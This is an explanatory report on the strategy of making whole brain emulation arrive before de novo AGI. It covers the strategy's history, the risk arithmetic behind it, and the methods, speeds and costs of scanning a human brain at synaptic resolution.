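# Making brain emulation arrive before de novo AGI: methods, costs and prospects

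## Brain emulation, de novo AGI and what it means to put one first

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain would have. Nobody has fully emulated any animal's brain, though some models already reproduce a few behaviors of worms and flies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It is called de novo AGI when it is built through engineering and machine learning rather than by copying a brain. Companies pursuing AGI take this approach and are much further along than researchers working on emulation. On present trends, de novo AGI will arrive well before a human emulation.

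Some people who worry about AI risk want to reverse that order, a strategy called emulation-first. An emulated person would probably start out with human motives, and people have long practice at understanding human minds, as the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours points out in *Whole brain emulation*. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that well-chosen emulations, thinking faster than biological humans, could then build de novo AGI more safely than we could. One worry is that humanity would have to survive two risky transitions when it might otherwise have faced only one.

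### Emulation and simulation

"Emulation" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) took that meaning from computer science in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an early roadmap whose terms researchers still use. An emulation mimics, at some chosen level of detail, the internal chain of cause and effect that produces a system's outward results, while a simulation mimics just the results.

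They also give a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. A rule f determines the next state from the current state and the inputs I, so x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a readout g gives the brain's behavior, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X(t), rule F and readout G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of the states. This excludes a model that gets the right outputs through a cleverly built G.

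Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with slightly different starting states will diverge in behavior. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's random noise. An emulation that meets it would behave in a way the original brain could have, though perhaps not exactly as the original did.

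Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and can write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages. This matters for emulation-first because a chatbot that imitates a trustworthy person is only as reliable as its resemblance to that person, and the resemblance is most likely to fail in new situations, where people would need to trust it.

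Software that emulates an old computer copies the stored bits and ignores the electrons in the circuits, because the electrons affect the computation only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains also have a level, somewhere between single atoms and whole brain regions, below which a summary can replace the fine detail. They call this scale separation and accept that emulation would be infeasible without it. If it holds, builders could emulate a brain without a theory of intelligence, using a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which those parts affect each other. Thought would emerge from the running model even if nobody understood how.

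### Neurons, synapses and the size of the task

These parts are mostly neurons, cells that receive electrical and chemical signals and fire a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when the combined input is strong enough. A neuron passes its signal to others across junctions called synapses, and may have thousands of them. Synapses vary in strength, and some make the receiving cell more likely to fire while others make it less likely. As the brain is used, synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear. These changes are called plasticity, and much of learning and memory seems to consist of them.

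A brain model can do surprisingly well without plasticity. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software copy of a fruit fly's brain that steers a simulated body as it walks and grooms itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the copy cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), which maps a whole fly brain, notes that real flies form long-term memories.

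Whether such a model already counts as an emulation depends on which list of requirements one uses. On the website of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as one that covers nearly all the neurons (95% on the website, 90% in the report itself), follows an accurate map of the synapses, includes diverse cell types and runs on the timescale of spikes. Plasticity is not on that list. Schons, who co-wrote the report, argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that any viable emulation needs plasticity, along with some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, and that no existing model has all of these. The minimal list may be enough for a laboratory demonstration of a fly emulation. But the longer list is the relevant one for emulation-first, because a human emulation that is supposed to carry out months of research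 has to remember what it did the day before.

Researchers plan to work up through a ladder of animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | 0.002 |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

The fly figure is close to an actual count. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports 139,255 neurons in one adult female. The human figure is much less certain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces it to a study of four men's brains and shows that so small a sample supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, gave an average of 67 billion. This uncertainty matters little here, because an error of a third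 is small compared with steps of several hundredfold.

From fly to mouse to human, brain volume grows faster than neuron count, so comparing neuron counts understates the increase in tissue to scan. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but more than 10,000 times the volume. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times the volume.

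### Generic and personal emulations

To build an emulation, researchers have to record activity in living brains, map the structure of preserved ones, and write models that combine the two kinds of data. The map shows which neurons connect, and the recordings help establish how strongly and quickly each one responds. A scientist quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain.

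Recording is the least advanced of these capabilities. Researchers can map dead tissue as fast as funding allows, but they have not yet recorded every neuron at once in any animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. The builders of a human emulation will therefore have to pool data from many brains, which is why Schons expects the first emulations to be "generic, rather than personality-preserving".

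A generic emulation works like a human brain but doesn't reproduce any particular person's. In Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme, it shows the full range of typical human behavior and can learn whatever a human can. A personal emulation resembles one individual's brain more than any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside whether it would be conscious or would *be* the person who was scanned. These questions mostly don't affect the safety argument for emulation-first, which concerns what emulations would do.

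A personal emulation should take longer than a generic one, because damage to the scanned tissue is harder to repair. If a slice tears during scanning, the builders of a generic emulation can patch the gap with typical wiring from another brain. In a personal emulation, the lost synapses may have held part of someone's memory, which no other brain can replace. A personal emulation may also need finer detail. At the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, the neuroscientist John Fiala thought that capturing an individual would require modeling at least every neuron's spikes and the changing state of its synapses. Other participants wanted to include the ion channels and voltages of the cell membranes as well. Schons's rough date of the late 2040s for a first human emulation rests on optimistic assumptions and covers only the generic kind.

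This is a problem for the strategy, because much of its appeal comes from choosing whom to copy. Eth imagines uploading people who are unusually intelligent and ethical, which requires personal emulations. He places a generic emulation between a true emulation and neuromorphic AGI, meaning AI that borrows some design features of the brain without copying any particular brain. Following Bostrom, he considers neuromorphic AGI the least safe type, because it would be as messy as a brain but with no guarantee of human values. A generic emulation ought to be safer, because it would have a complete human brain design. But it would have no life history to check and no friends to vouch for it. If a generic emulation counts as success, success would come earlier, but there would be less reason to want it.

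### What "first" could mean

Eth defines de novo AGI as AGI built from the ground up out of algorithms. When he wrote in 2017, this was a forecast about several lines of research. Today it mainly describes large language models and the agents companies build from them. These systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which makes them human-like in some respects, but their architecture differs from the brain's, and their makers do not try to reproduce the workings of any particular brain.

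Whether de novo AGI already exists is disputed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize, which ran one of the model's most striking evaluations, declined to call it AGI.

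The date of AGI's arrival can shift by years depending on the definition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports the view of Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas that AGI came with the first large language models, which were clumsy but could attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach would not call a system AGI if it has to read the whole internet before it can reason. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese essay on how to tell when AGI has really arrived, gives reasons to think that Astra did not meet OpenAI's definition at its release. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but only 41.4% on a test that resembles ordinary office workflows.

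Emulation has already failed to arrive before AGI on the loosest definition of AGI, and it has little time left on the charter's. Two other milestones could define the goal instead.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* describes it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A very capable model might exist for some years before the economy changed that much, so transformative AI could arrive later than AGI. 80,000 Hours counts emulation itself as a form of transformative AI, so speeding up emulation could bring the upheaval forward even while it changed who led it.

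Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Agüera y Arcas says in Musser's article that people often mean this now when they say "AGI". It is probably the last of the three lines to be crossed, and it fits the purpose of the strategy best. Emulations are supposed to help humanity through the arrival of AI that it could not otherwise control, and they can still do that after a chatbot has passed a test for AGI, provided the AI of the time remains controllable. Whether emulation can come first therefore depends on whether enough capable emulations could be at work before de novo AI outgrows human oversight, not on whether existing AI counts as AGI.

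To matter, emulations would also have to arrive early enough, run fast enough and be numerous enough. One emulation running slowly in one laboratory a week before superintelligence would technically have come first but would change nothing. Eth observes that the economist Robin Hanson, in describing a society run by emulations, assumes they appear long before de novo AGI otherwise would have.

### Three ways to change the order

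The outcome depends on the gap between two dates, and there are three ways to work on it.

One way to put emulation first is to speed it up with more money and people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it, so the field has plenty of room to grow. But a larger budget does not shorten steps that have to happen one after another.

Another way is to delay de novo AGI through a pause, meaning an enforced international halt to, or strict limit on, developing more capable AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a skeptical analysis, concludes that most of the value of early investment in emulation comes from a narrow scenario in which a global moratorium gives the technology time to mature and emulations then greatly reduce the risk. It considers both conditions unlikely.

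The remaining option is to use early AI to speed up emulation, with today's models tracing neurons, fitting equations and planning experiments. It appeals to people who think the other two options are hopeless, since they expect AGI to arrive anyway. Schons expects extraordinary acceleration of some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply through a pipeline with dozens of dependent steps, many of them tied to the chemistry of real tissue. AI that could compress decades of neuroscience into a few years might also already be the AGI that emulation was meant to precede, unless a pause held AI at that level while the work continued.

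## How the emulation-first strategy arose and what it requires

### From research goal to safety plan

Brain emulation began as a research goal unconnected to AI safety. Randal Koene, who founded Carboncopies, recalls in *The Transhumanist Reader* that he coined the term "whole brain emulation" in early 2000, on a mailing list about mind uploading. He thought "uploading" better described moving a mind out of a brain, and he wanted a separate term for running the copy.

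The roadmap came eight years later. Carboncopies describes it as a compilation of follow-up articles by people who had attended a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom opened it with their reasons for taking emulation seriously: it would give neuroscientists an ideal test bed, copyable brains could transform the economy, individuals might be able to keep backups of themselves, and a working emulation would test theories of mind. They did not list protection from AI, and they counted the potential for partial results to feed into AI as a benefit. Safety-minded people later came to see that potential as a main danger of the work.

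The roadmap contributed to the strategy by making emulation seem like something one could plan for. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal, apparently achievable with extrapolated versions of existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. They also borrowed the computer scientist Nick Szabo's idea that designers of a speculative technology should list their untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. It's natural to consider funding a technology with a visible route over a rival without one, but AI has since advanced much faster than emulation.

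The safety argument began in a small community around the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. People at both tentatively thought it would be better to have emulations before de novo AI, because emulations would start out with human motives. One supporter compared two worlds in an online discussion. In one, the best scientists switch on an AI they believe is friendly. In the other, they upload a thousand leading engineers, physicists, psychologists and philosophers, and if a few turn out to be dangerous, the rest can restrain them.

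Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, agreed about the preferable order but disagreed about what it implied. He pointed out that the technology most likely to get humanity through safely is not necessarily the best use of additional money. He also thought it was unclear whether the theory of safe AI or the institutions for governing emulations needed the longer head start. And he argued that whichever technology would arrive with less warning might deserve more effort from the few people planning far ahead, because others would prepare for the one they could see coming.

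Shulman then developed the case with Anna Salamon, who presented it in a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon argued that the present world is unstable. It will end in totalitarianism, human extinction, or an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself far past human level) that people either control or fail to control. A world with emulations is also unstable, because if biological researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Emulation is therefore at best a temporary stage, but Salamon thought a good outcome was probably more likely from a world with emulations than from the present one.

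Much of her reasoning was about time. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a project had the same lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than biological ones, those researchers would have four thousand years of working time to spend on safety before a rival caught up. Faster computers would also normally make AI experiments run too fast for people to follow, but emulated researchers would speed up along with the computers.

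The advantage depends on how fast the emulations run. At a hundred times human speed, the four-year lead gives them four hundred subjective years, which is still a lot, but at human speed it gives them only four and the advantage disappears.

### A push that moves two technologies

Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. She named three inputs: computer hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience, which would turn the images into a working model. She said hardware progress is hard to influence. Imaging is well suited to automation, and some efforts to automate it had already succeeded. That left computational neuroscience as the most likely bottleneck, and more research funding could help there. In 2026, Schons took a similar view, that the central difficulty is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters correctly, not storing or computing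 them.

All three inputs also speed up brain-like AI, so any program has to be judged by how far it brings each technology forward. Suppose emulation is due in E years and uncontrollable AI in A years, and a research program brings them forward by e and a years. Emulation comes first only if E − e is less than A − a, which means the program's differential effect, e − a, has to exceed the existing gap, E − A.

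Suppose, hypothetically, that emulation is 30 years away and AI is 15, and that a program brings emulation forward by 12 years and AI by 2. Emulation then arrives in 18 years and AI in 13. AI still comes first, and humanity has two fewer years to prepare for it. A program that speeds up emulation without putting it ahead of AI can therefore do more harm than no program, unless it barely speeds up AI.

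Salamon also raised the possibility that a partly controlled AGI could come first and produce the emulations, which would then help build more advanced AGI. This is an early version of the hope that AI tools will develop brain emulation.

### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom (2014) gave the strategy its most careful examination in *Superintelligence* and was doubtful. Humanity would face one dangerous transition if AI came first but two if emulation did, because emulations would go on to build AI. Bostrom considers AI the more powerful technology in the end. Mature AI would make emulations obsolete for nearly everything except preserving particular people's minds, but emulations would not make AI obsolete.

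Let p₁ be the probability that the arrival of emulation ends in existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Let p₂ be the probability that, if humanity survives that, the later arrival of AI ends in one. The total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂, and emulation-first is safer only if this is less than q, the risk of going straight to AI.

If q is 30% and p₁ is 10%, for example, then p₂ must be below about 22%. If q is only 10%, no improvement in the AI transition can make up for a p₁ of 10%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why Bostrom thought only people who are quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage AI should find the route attractive.

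He did expect p₂ to be lower than q. Emulations would be numerous and fast, so AI would have less of an advantage over the minds trying to control it. The leading project could also use its lead in the way Salamon described. In Bostrom's example, emulations running 100,000 times faster than people could do fifty thousand years of thinking in a six-month lead. The example assumes that the first emulations are cooperative, patient and focused on safety, and that nobody disturbs them.

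It is harder to be confident that p₁ is small. Salamon herself warned that many copies of a single person could take over by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. A government could also keep restoring an emulation to a saved state in which it had the preferred loyalties. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, adds that emulation might arrive more abruptly than AI, and suggests that an argument relying on so many detailed lines of reasoning may be brittle.

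The guide lists the circumstances in which Bostrom thought promoting emulation made most sense. The person promoting it should:

- doubt that humans will solve the control problem, that is, the problem of keeping a superintelligent AI doing what people want;
- be fairly unworried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition, and a world divided among many competing powers;
- expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default;
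- want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

The timing requirement is the most demanding of these. Hurrying emulation would only waste preparation time if it were sure to come first anyway, and would not close the gap if it were far behind. In 2014 Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, which meant 2029 to 2034 at the earliest, because it needed so many laborious preliminary steps. Speeding it up would therefore matter mainly if AI came late. Schons's rough date for even a generic human emulation is the late 2040s, so the two technologies no longer look close in time.

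### Revival as AI sped up

Interest in the strategy revived in 2023 because of developments in AI rather than a breakthrough in emulation. In May of that year, about thirty researchers met near Oxford at a workshop held by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports ambitious technologies. According to the institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), earlier discussions had generally assumed that emulation was far off and the date of AGI very uncertain. Many people had since moved their AGI forecasts closer, and some wanted to know whether emulation could keep up. The prospect of earlier AGI made people want the strategy more, but it also made the strategy less likely to work.

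The organizers said that the strategy was viable only if AGI was not extremely near, a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and the acceleration did not bring other risks or ethical problems.

Participants disagreed about how near AGI was, though an informal survey found a trend toward taking short timelines seriously. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI alignment, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. David Dalrymple of Oxford University presented an uploading plan designed around a ten-year AI timeline.

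They were even further apart on how quickly emulation could come. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome talked about uploading a human brain within five years. He was counting on transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to learn the structural "language" of the brain. Another group wanted to include non-neuronal cells and signals that bypass synapses, and expected a complete model to take fifty years. The difference comes largely from disagreement about what an emulation must include. Nobody can say how far money would shorten the work until researchers know which view is closer to the truth.

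On the condition about risk, participants repeated the worry that understanding human cognition might speed up AI development. They also discussed failed uploads, privacy breaches, and the mistreatment of emulations that might be conscious.

More than sixty people came to the next workshop, in Berkeley in May 2024. The foreword to its report, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024), openly discusses changing the order in which the two technologies arrive. But the program had broadened. Besides "hi-fi" emulation, which is close to what Sandberg and Bostrom meant, participants considered "lo-fi" models built from partial data, brain-computer interfaces, and AI with built-in prosocial traits.

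Proponents of a lo-fi project from the 2023 workshop wanted to record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, fit an artificial neural network to the recordings, and then scan the brain to check the match. This could be much quicker than understanding the brain first. But a network fitted to behavior is closer to a simulation than to an emulation, and has the same weakness as the chatbot trained on a diary, at least until the scan confirms that the network and the brain work alike inside. A lo-fi model therefore saves time but gives up some of the reason for wanting an emulation.

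The stated aims had changed again by the 2025 workshop in San Francisco. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* (2025) proposed that neurotechnology might help people collaborate or compete with AI systems, or offer insights into building more human-like AGI. None of these aims requires emulation to arrive before AGI, and building human-like AGI from partial knowledge of the brain is close to the neuromorphic AI that Bostrom wanted to avoid. The invitation, *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025), calls the field a possible AI defense strategy and mentions a $1 million prize for lo-fi emulation.

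Work on a new roadmap went slowly. The 2023 participants hoped to publish one at the 2024 workshop, but a working group there was still planning the chapters and estimated that it needed a few more months. Foresight Institute (2025) listed a talk called "Implementing the WBE Roadmap" for the following year.

### What has to be true

Put together, these texts commit a supporter of emulation-first to something like the following premises.

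1. *If de novo AI comes first, humans will probably lose control of it.* Otherwise there is little reason to accept an extra transition. Brain research cannot settle this. The relevant evidence is how well people manage to align and control increasingly capable AI.

2. *Enough time remains, or a pause can provide it.* Forecasts for AGI and superintelligence bear on this, as do the prospects of a halt that governments could enforce for decades.

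3. *Researchers can build a human emulation, and a deliberate effort can bring it forward by many years.* This depends on the speed and cost of scanning, on whether a scan and some recordings are enough to produce a working brain, and on how many of the steps are serial. Published schedules and the performance of AI tools in the laboratory are the best available evidence.

4. *The effort speeds up emulation by more than it speeds up dangerous AI.* Salamon's worry about brain-like AI has probably lost some of its force, because large language models have advanced so quickly without copying any particular brain. The same success makes the gap harder to close.

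5. *The first emulations will reduce the risk from later AI by more than their own arrival adds.* They would need to be trustworthy, and also fast and numerous enough to use a lead. The computing cost of running them therefore matters as much as the date of the first one.

6. *No other use of the same money and talent would do more good.* This is Shulman's point about the next dollar. The obvious comparison is with biological intelligence enhancement, which would also put more capable people to work before AI gets out of hand.

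The strategy needs all six of these conditions to hold. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all six holding would be about 26%. But they are not independent. A pause of several decades would provide the time needed and also make it much more plausible that a deliberate effort could complete the work. Very short AI timelines would make both conditions less likely to hold.

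When Schons first heard people seriously discuss running a brain on a computer, in 2023, he found the idea absurd. When he began to research it, he mainly wanted to limit the dangers of advanced AI. He hoped that AI models might act more in line with human values if researchers could put thought and behavior from human brains directly into them. This plan differs from building emulations first, but it also needs the neuroscience to arrive in time. In 2026 Schons wrote that the speed of AI development had left him "less certain about this assumption". He had also become more confident about the engineering, and now thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades. He now puts more weight on its value to science, such as trying some mental-health experiments on a model before anyone performs them on a living brain.

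## Scanning a human brain: methods, speed and cost

Mapping the brain's structure is the part of emulation with the clearest route to completion. Researchers have already carried out every step on small pieces of tissue, and most of the remaining work is scaling up. It is also the part that extra money can most easily speed up, because a thousand microscopes can scan a thousand pieces of tissue at once. The cost depends on which microscopes are used and how many errors people have to correct in the results.

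### Why the scan destroys the brain

The thinnest axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) wide. To follow them and find the synapses, a microscope has to record the tissue in voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, about 10 to 20 nanometers across, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

No instrument can do that in a living brain. The best functional MRI resolves details of about 100,000 nanometers. Light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes that can pick out single cells see only about a millimeter deep. Ordinary light microscopes also blur together objects less than about 250 nanometers apart, even in clear tissue. Electron microscopes show far finer detail, but only in very thin slices or at a freshly cut surface. X-rays can pass through several millimeters of tissue, but the dose needed to see synapses can damage even preserved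 samples.

Researchers who map synapses therefore start with a dead brain, preserved with chemicals, and usually cut it up. A person chosen for copying would not survive the scan. The builders would also get only one attempt at each brain, which matters most for a personal emulation. If they learned afterwards that they should have labeled another protein, they could not label it in that brain.

### From preserved tissue to a wiring diagram

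Technicians begin by pumping preservatives through the brain's blood vessels around the moment of death, which keeps its structure intact. They then remove the brain and cut it into slabs about a millimeter thick. This first cut is harder with larger brains.

For electron microscopy, a diamond knife cuts the slabs into sections 30 to 40 nanometers thick. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, describe an automated machine that collects over 4,000 sections a day, each about a square millimeter. That is only 0.16 cubic millimeters of tissue, and a human brain would yield about 30 billion such sections. They estimate that with wider blades, 200 machines could section a mouse brain in two days but would still need 11 years for a human brain. Sections also fold, warp, tear and go missing, and a millimeter of axon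 can cross 25,000 of them, so the tracing software has many chances to make errors.

Expansion microscopy avoids most of the cutting by using chemistry to enlarge the tissue. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent in diapers, loosen the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue apart roughly evenly. Repeating the process with more gels can make a sample 24 times larger in each direction within four or five days.

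At that expansion, volume grows almost 14,000-fold. A 1.2-liter human brain would become about 17,000 liters of gel, more than 3.5 meters long, so technicians would have to process it in pieces. If they divided the brain into 1.2 million blocks, each holding a cubic millimeter of original tissue, and spent an hour and a half on each, the handling alone would occupy about a thousand people for a year. Nobody yet has a reliable way to cut the tissue cleanly, before or after swelling. Gels can also expand unevenly or get damaged in handling.

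The tissue also needs stains, because cell boundaries are otherwise hard to see. Electron microscopists use heavy metals such as osmium, and can now get them to penetrate an entire mouse brain. Expanded tissue takes fluorescent dyes and antibodies. The antibodies can label particular proteins, but each extra round of them requires imaging the tissue again.

After imaging, software aligns neighboring images, and small misalignments are a leading cause of later errors. A scan of a human brain with 10-nanometer voxels and two bytes per voxel would take up about 2.4 zettabytes, roughly a seventh of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025. Researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without making them harder to trace. The compressed scan would fit on about $200 million worth of hard disks at 2023 prices, so storage is unlikely to stop a project that can afford the microscopes.

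Neural networks then assign each voxel to a neuron. Their errors are either splits, which break one neuron into several pieces, or merges, which join pieces of different neurons. People find and fix these errors by hand, and this proofreading has so far been the slowest and most expensive step.

### Electrons, swollen tissue and X-rays

Electron microscopy has produced nearly every existing map at synaptic resolution. Its voxels can be as small as 4 nanometers across, and the fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once. But the images are gray and contain little molecular information. They show a synapse's location and size but not which receptor proteins it contains, which a model builder needs to know to work out what the synapse does.

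Expansion microscopy can identify some of a brain's molecules as well as trace its wiring. The most convincing demonstration is LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. They expanded pieces of mouse cortex and hippocampus, stained all the protein, and imaged them on a standard light microscope. The effective resolution was about 20 nanometers across and 50 deep, which let them trace neurons about as accurately as with electron microscopy. In the same tissue they labeled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and others that reveal gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells. They also trained a program to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural images alone, which could reduce the number of staining rounds.

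E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organization, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins that acts as a barcode (Payne 2024, *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*). Eighteen markers, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible barcodes. If two fragments on either side of a damaged section carry the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron.

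The pilot study, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, covered about 0.01 cubic millimeters of mouse hippocampus. The protein barcodes made automatic tracing of the labeled neurons eight times more accurate and let software reconnect fibers across gaps of tenths of a millimeter.

The difficulty is labeling every neuron. Viruses deliver the genes for the markers, and even a good virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. The neurons must also be alive to make the proteins. Copying a person with barcodes would therefore require gene therapy throughout the brain before death, which makes the method much easier to imagine for mice than for people.

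X-ray imaging requires the least cutting of the brain. An international consortium called SYNAPSE aims to map a whole human brain using about ten synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimeter per minute. At that speed, one beamline would take a little over two years to scan a human brain. The consortium's next target, 12 cubic millimeters per minute, would reduce that to about 70 days.

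But SYNAPSE works at a resolution of 300 nanometers, which is too coarse to show synapses, and has no plans to go finer. Voxels of 20 nanometers would be 15 times smaller in each direction, so a scan would need 3,375 times as many. At the same voxel rate, it would take more than 600 years instead of 70 days. Logan Collins, who also worked on the comparison of imaging methods, has estimated that one optimized beamline could do this scan in about a year. His approach would combine X-rays with expanded tissue, and would need much better detectors and expansion on a scale nobody has attempted.

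| Method | Finest detail | Molecular information | Largest traced samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | about 4 nm across, 30–45 nm deep | very little | whole fly nervous systems |
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | about 20 nm across, 50 nm deep | several proteins, more with extra rounds | 0.001 mm³ of mouse brain |
| Expansion with barcodes (PRISM) | similar in principle | 23 channels in the pilot | 0.01 mm³ of mouse brain, labeled neurons only |
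| X-ray | under 40 nm in special conditions, 300 nm at high speed | little so far | small pieces of fly and mouse brain |

### How many microscopes a human brain would need

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimeters, or 500 million billion voxels at a resolution of 10 nanometers. A 91-beam electron microscope can scan about 200 million voxels a second on average, including downtime. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 such machines would need about four years to scan one mouse brain, or 80 scope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take roughly 190,000 scope-years.

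The 20-machine figure is a projection, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, though some discussions of emulation quote it as an achieved result. Imaging has been slower in practice. One 61-beam machine took 326 days to image a cubic millimeter of human cortex, though with finer voxels. At that speed, one machine would take about a million years to image a human brain.

Scanning a human brain in ten years at the projected speed would take about 19,000 electron microscopes running around the clock. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 30,000, which is close enough given how rough the inputs are. Advanced machines cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, and maintaining them costs about as much again every three to five years. A reasonable middle estimate of the total is around $100 billion.

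The scan could cost much more. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that an hour on such a machine costs $1,000 to $5,000, and 190,000 scope-years at $1,000 an hour comes to $1.7 trillion. Those rates probably overstate what a dedicated factory would pay, because they would also make a mouse scan several times more expensive than planners expect.

LICONN is slower still in its present form. It imaged about 0.001 cubic millimeters in 6.5 hours, or roughly 1.3 cubic millimeters per scope-year, so a human brain would take about 900,000 scope-years. But it used an ordinary microscope that wasn't optimized for speed. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organization, has built a light-sheet microscope called ExA-SPIM, which illuminates a whole plane of tissue at a time and records voxels about 56 times faster. At that speed, a human brain would take about 16,000 scope-years. At up to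 $250,000 each, enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost roughly $4 billion.

This is the most encouraging figure for anyone who wants to scan a human brain soon, but it depends on a microscope that does not exist. ExA-SPIM is fast because its voxels are coarse, at best 1,000 nanometers across and 2,500 deep. Collins and colleagues point out that even expanding the tissue 24-fold in each direction would shrink these only to about 42 by 104 nanometers, probably too coarse to trace a connectome. Matching LICONN's voxels would require about 100-fold expansion, or much sharper optics that are just as fast.

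Barcodes might help here, since software could tell neighboring neurons apart by color even in blurrier images. Payne calls advances like ExA-SPIM essential to E11's plans. Collins and colleagues think the idea is worth testing but found little data on how much barcodes could make up for lower resolution.

Another method gives a similar total. In one recent experiment, researchers doubled the size of a mouse's olfactory bulb in a gel that dissolves under ultraviolet light. They imaged the top layer with a high-resolution light-sheet microscope, dissolved it, and imaged the next, finishing in ten days. They could follow axons but not all of the dendrites (the branches that receive signals) and synapses. If 4.5-fold expansion solved that problem, scanning a human brain would take about 11,000 microscope-years. At $300,000 per microscope, the microscopes needed to finish in one year would cost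 about $3.4 billion.

| Method | Status of the speed | Scope-years per human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 61-beam electron microscope | achieved on 1 mm³ | about 1,050,000 |
| LICONN on a standard microscope | achieved on 0.001 mm³ | about 900,000 |
| Fast transmission electron microscope | projected | about 330,000 |
| 91-beam electron microscope | projected | about 190,000 |
| LICONN preparation with 56-times-faster optics | hypothetical | about 16,000 |
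| Dissolving gel with 4.5-fold expansion | hypothetical | about 11,000 |

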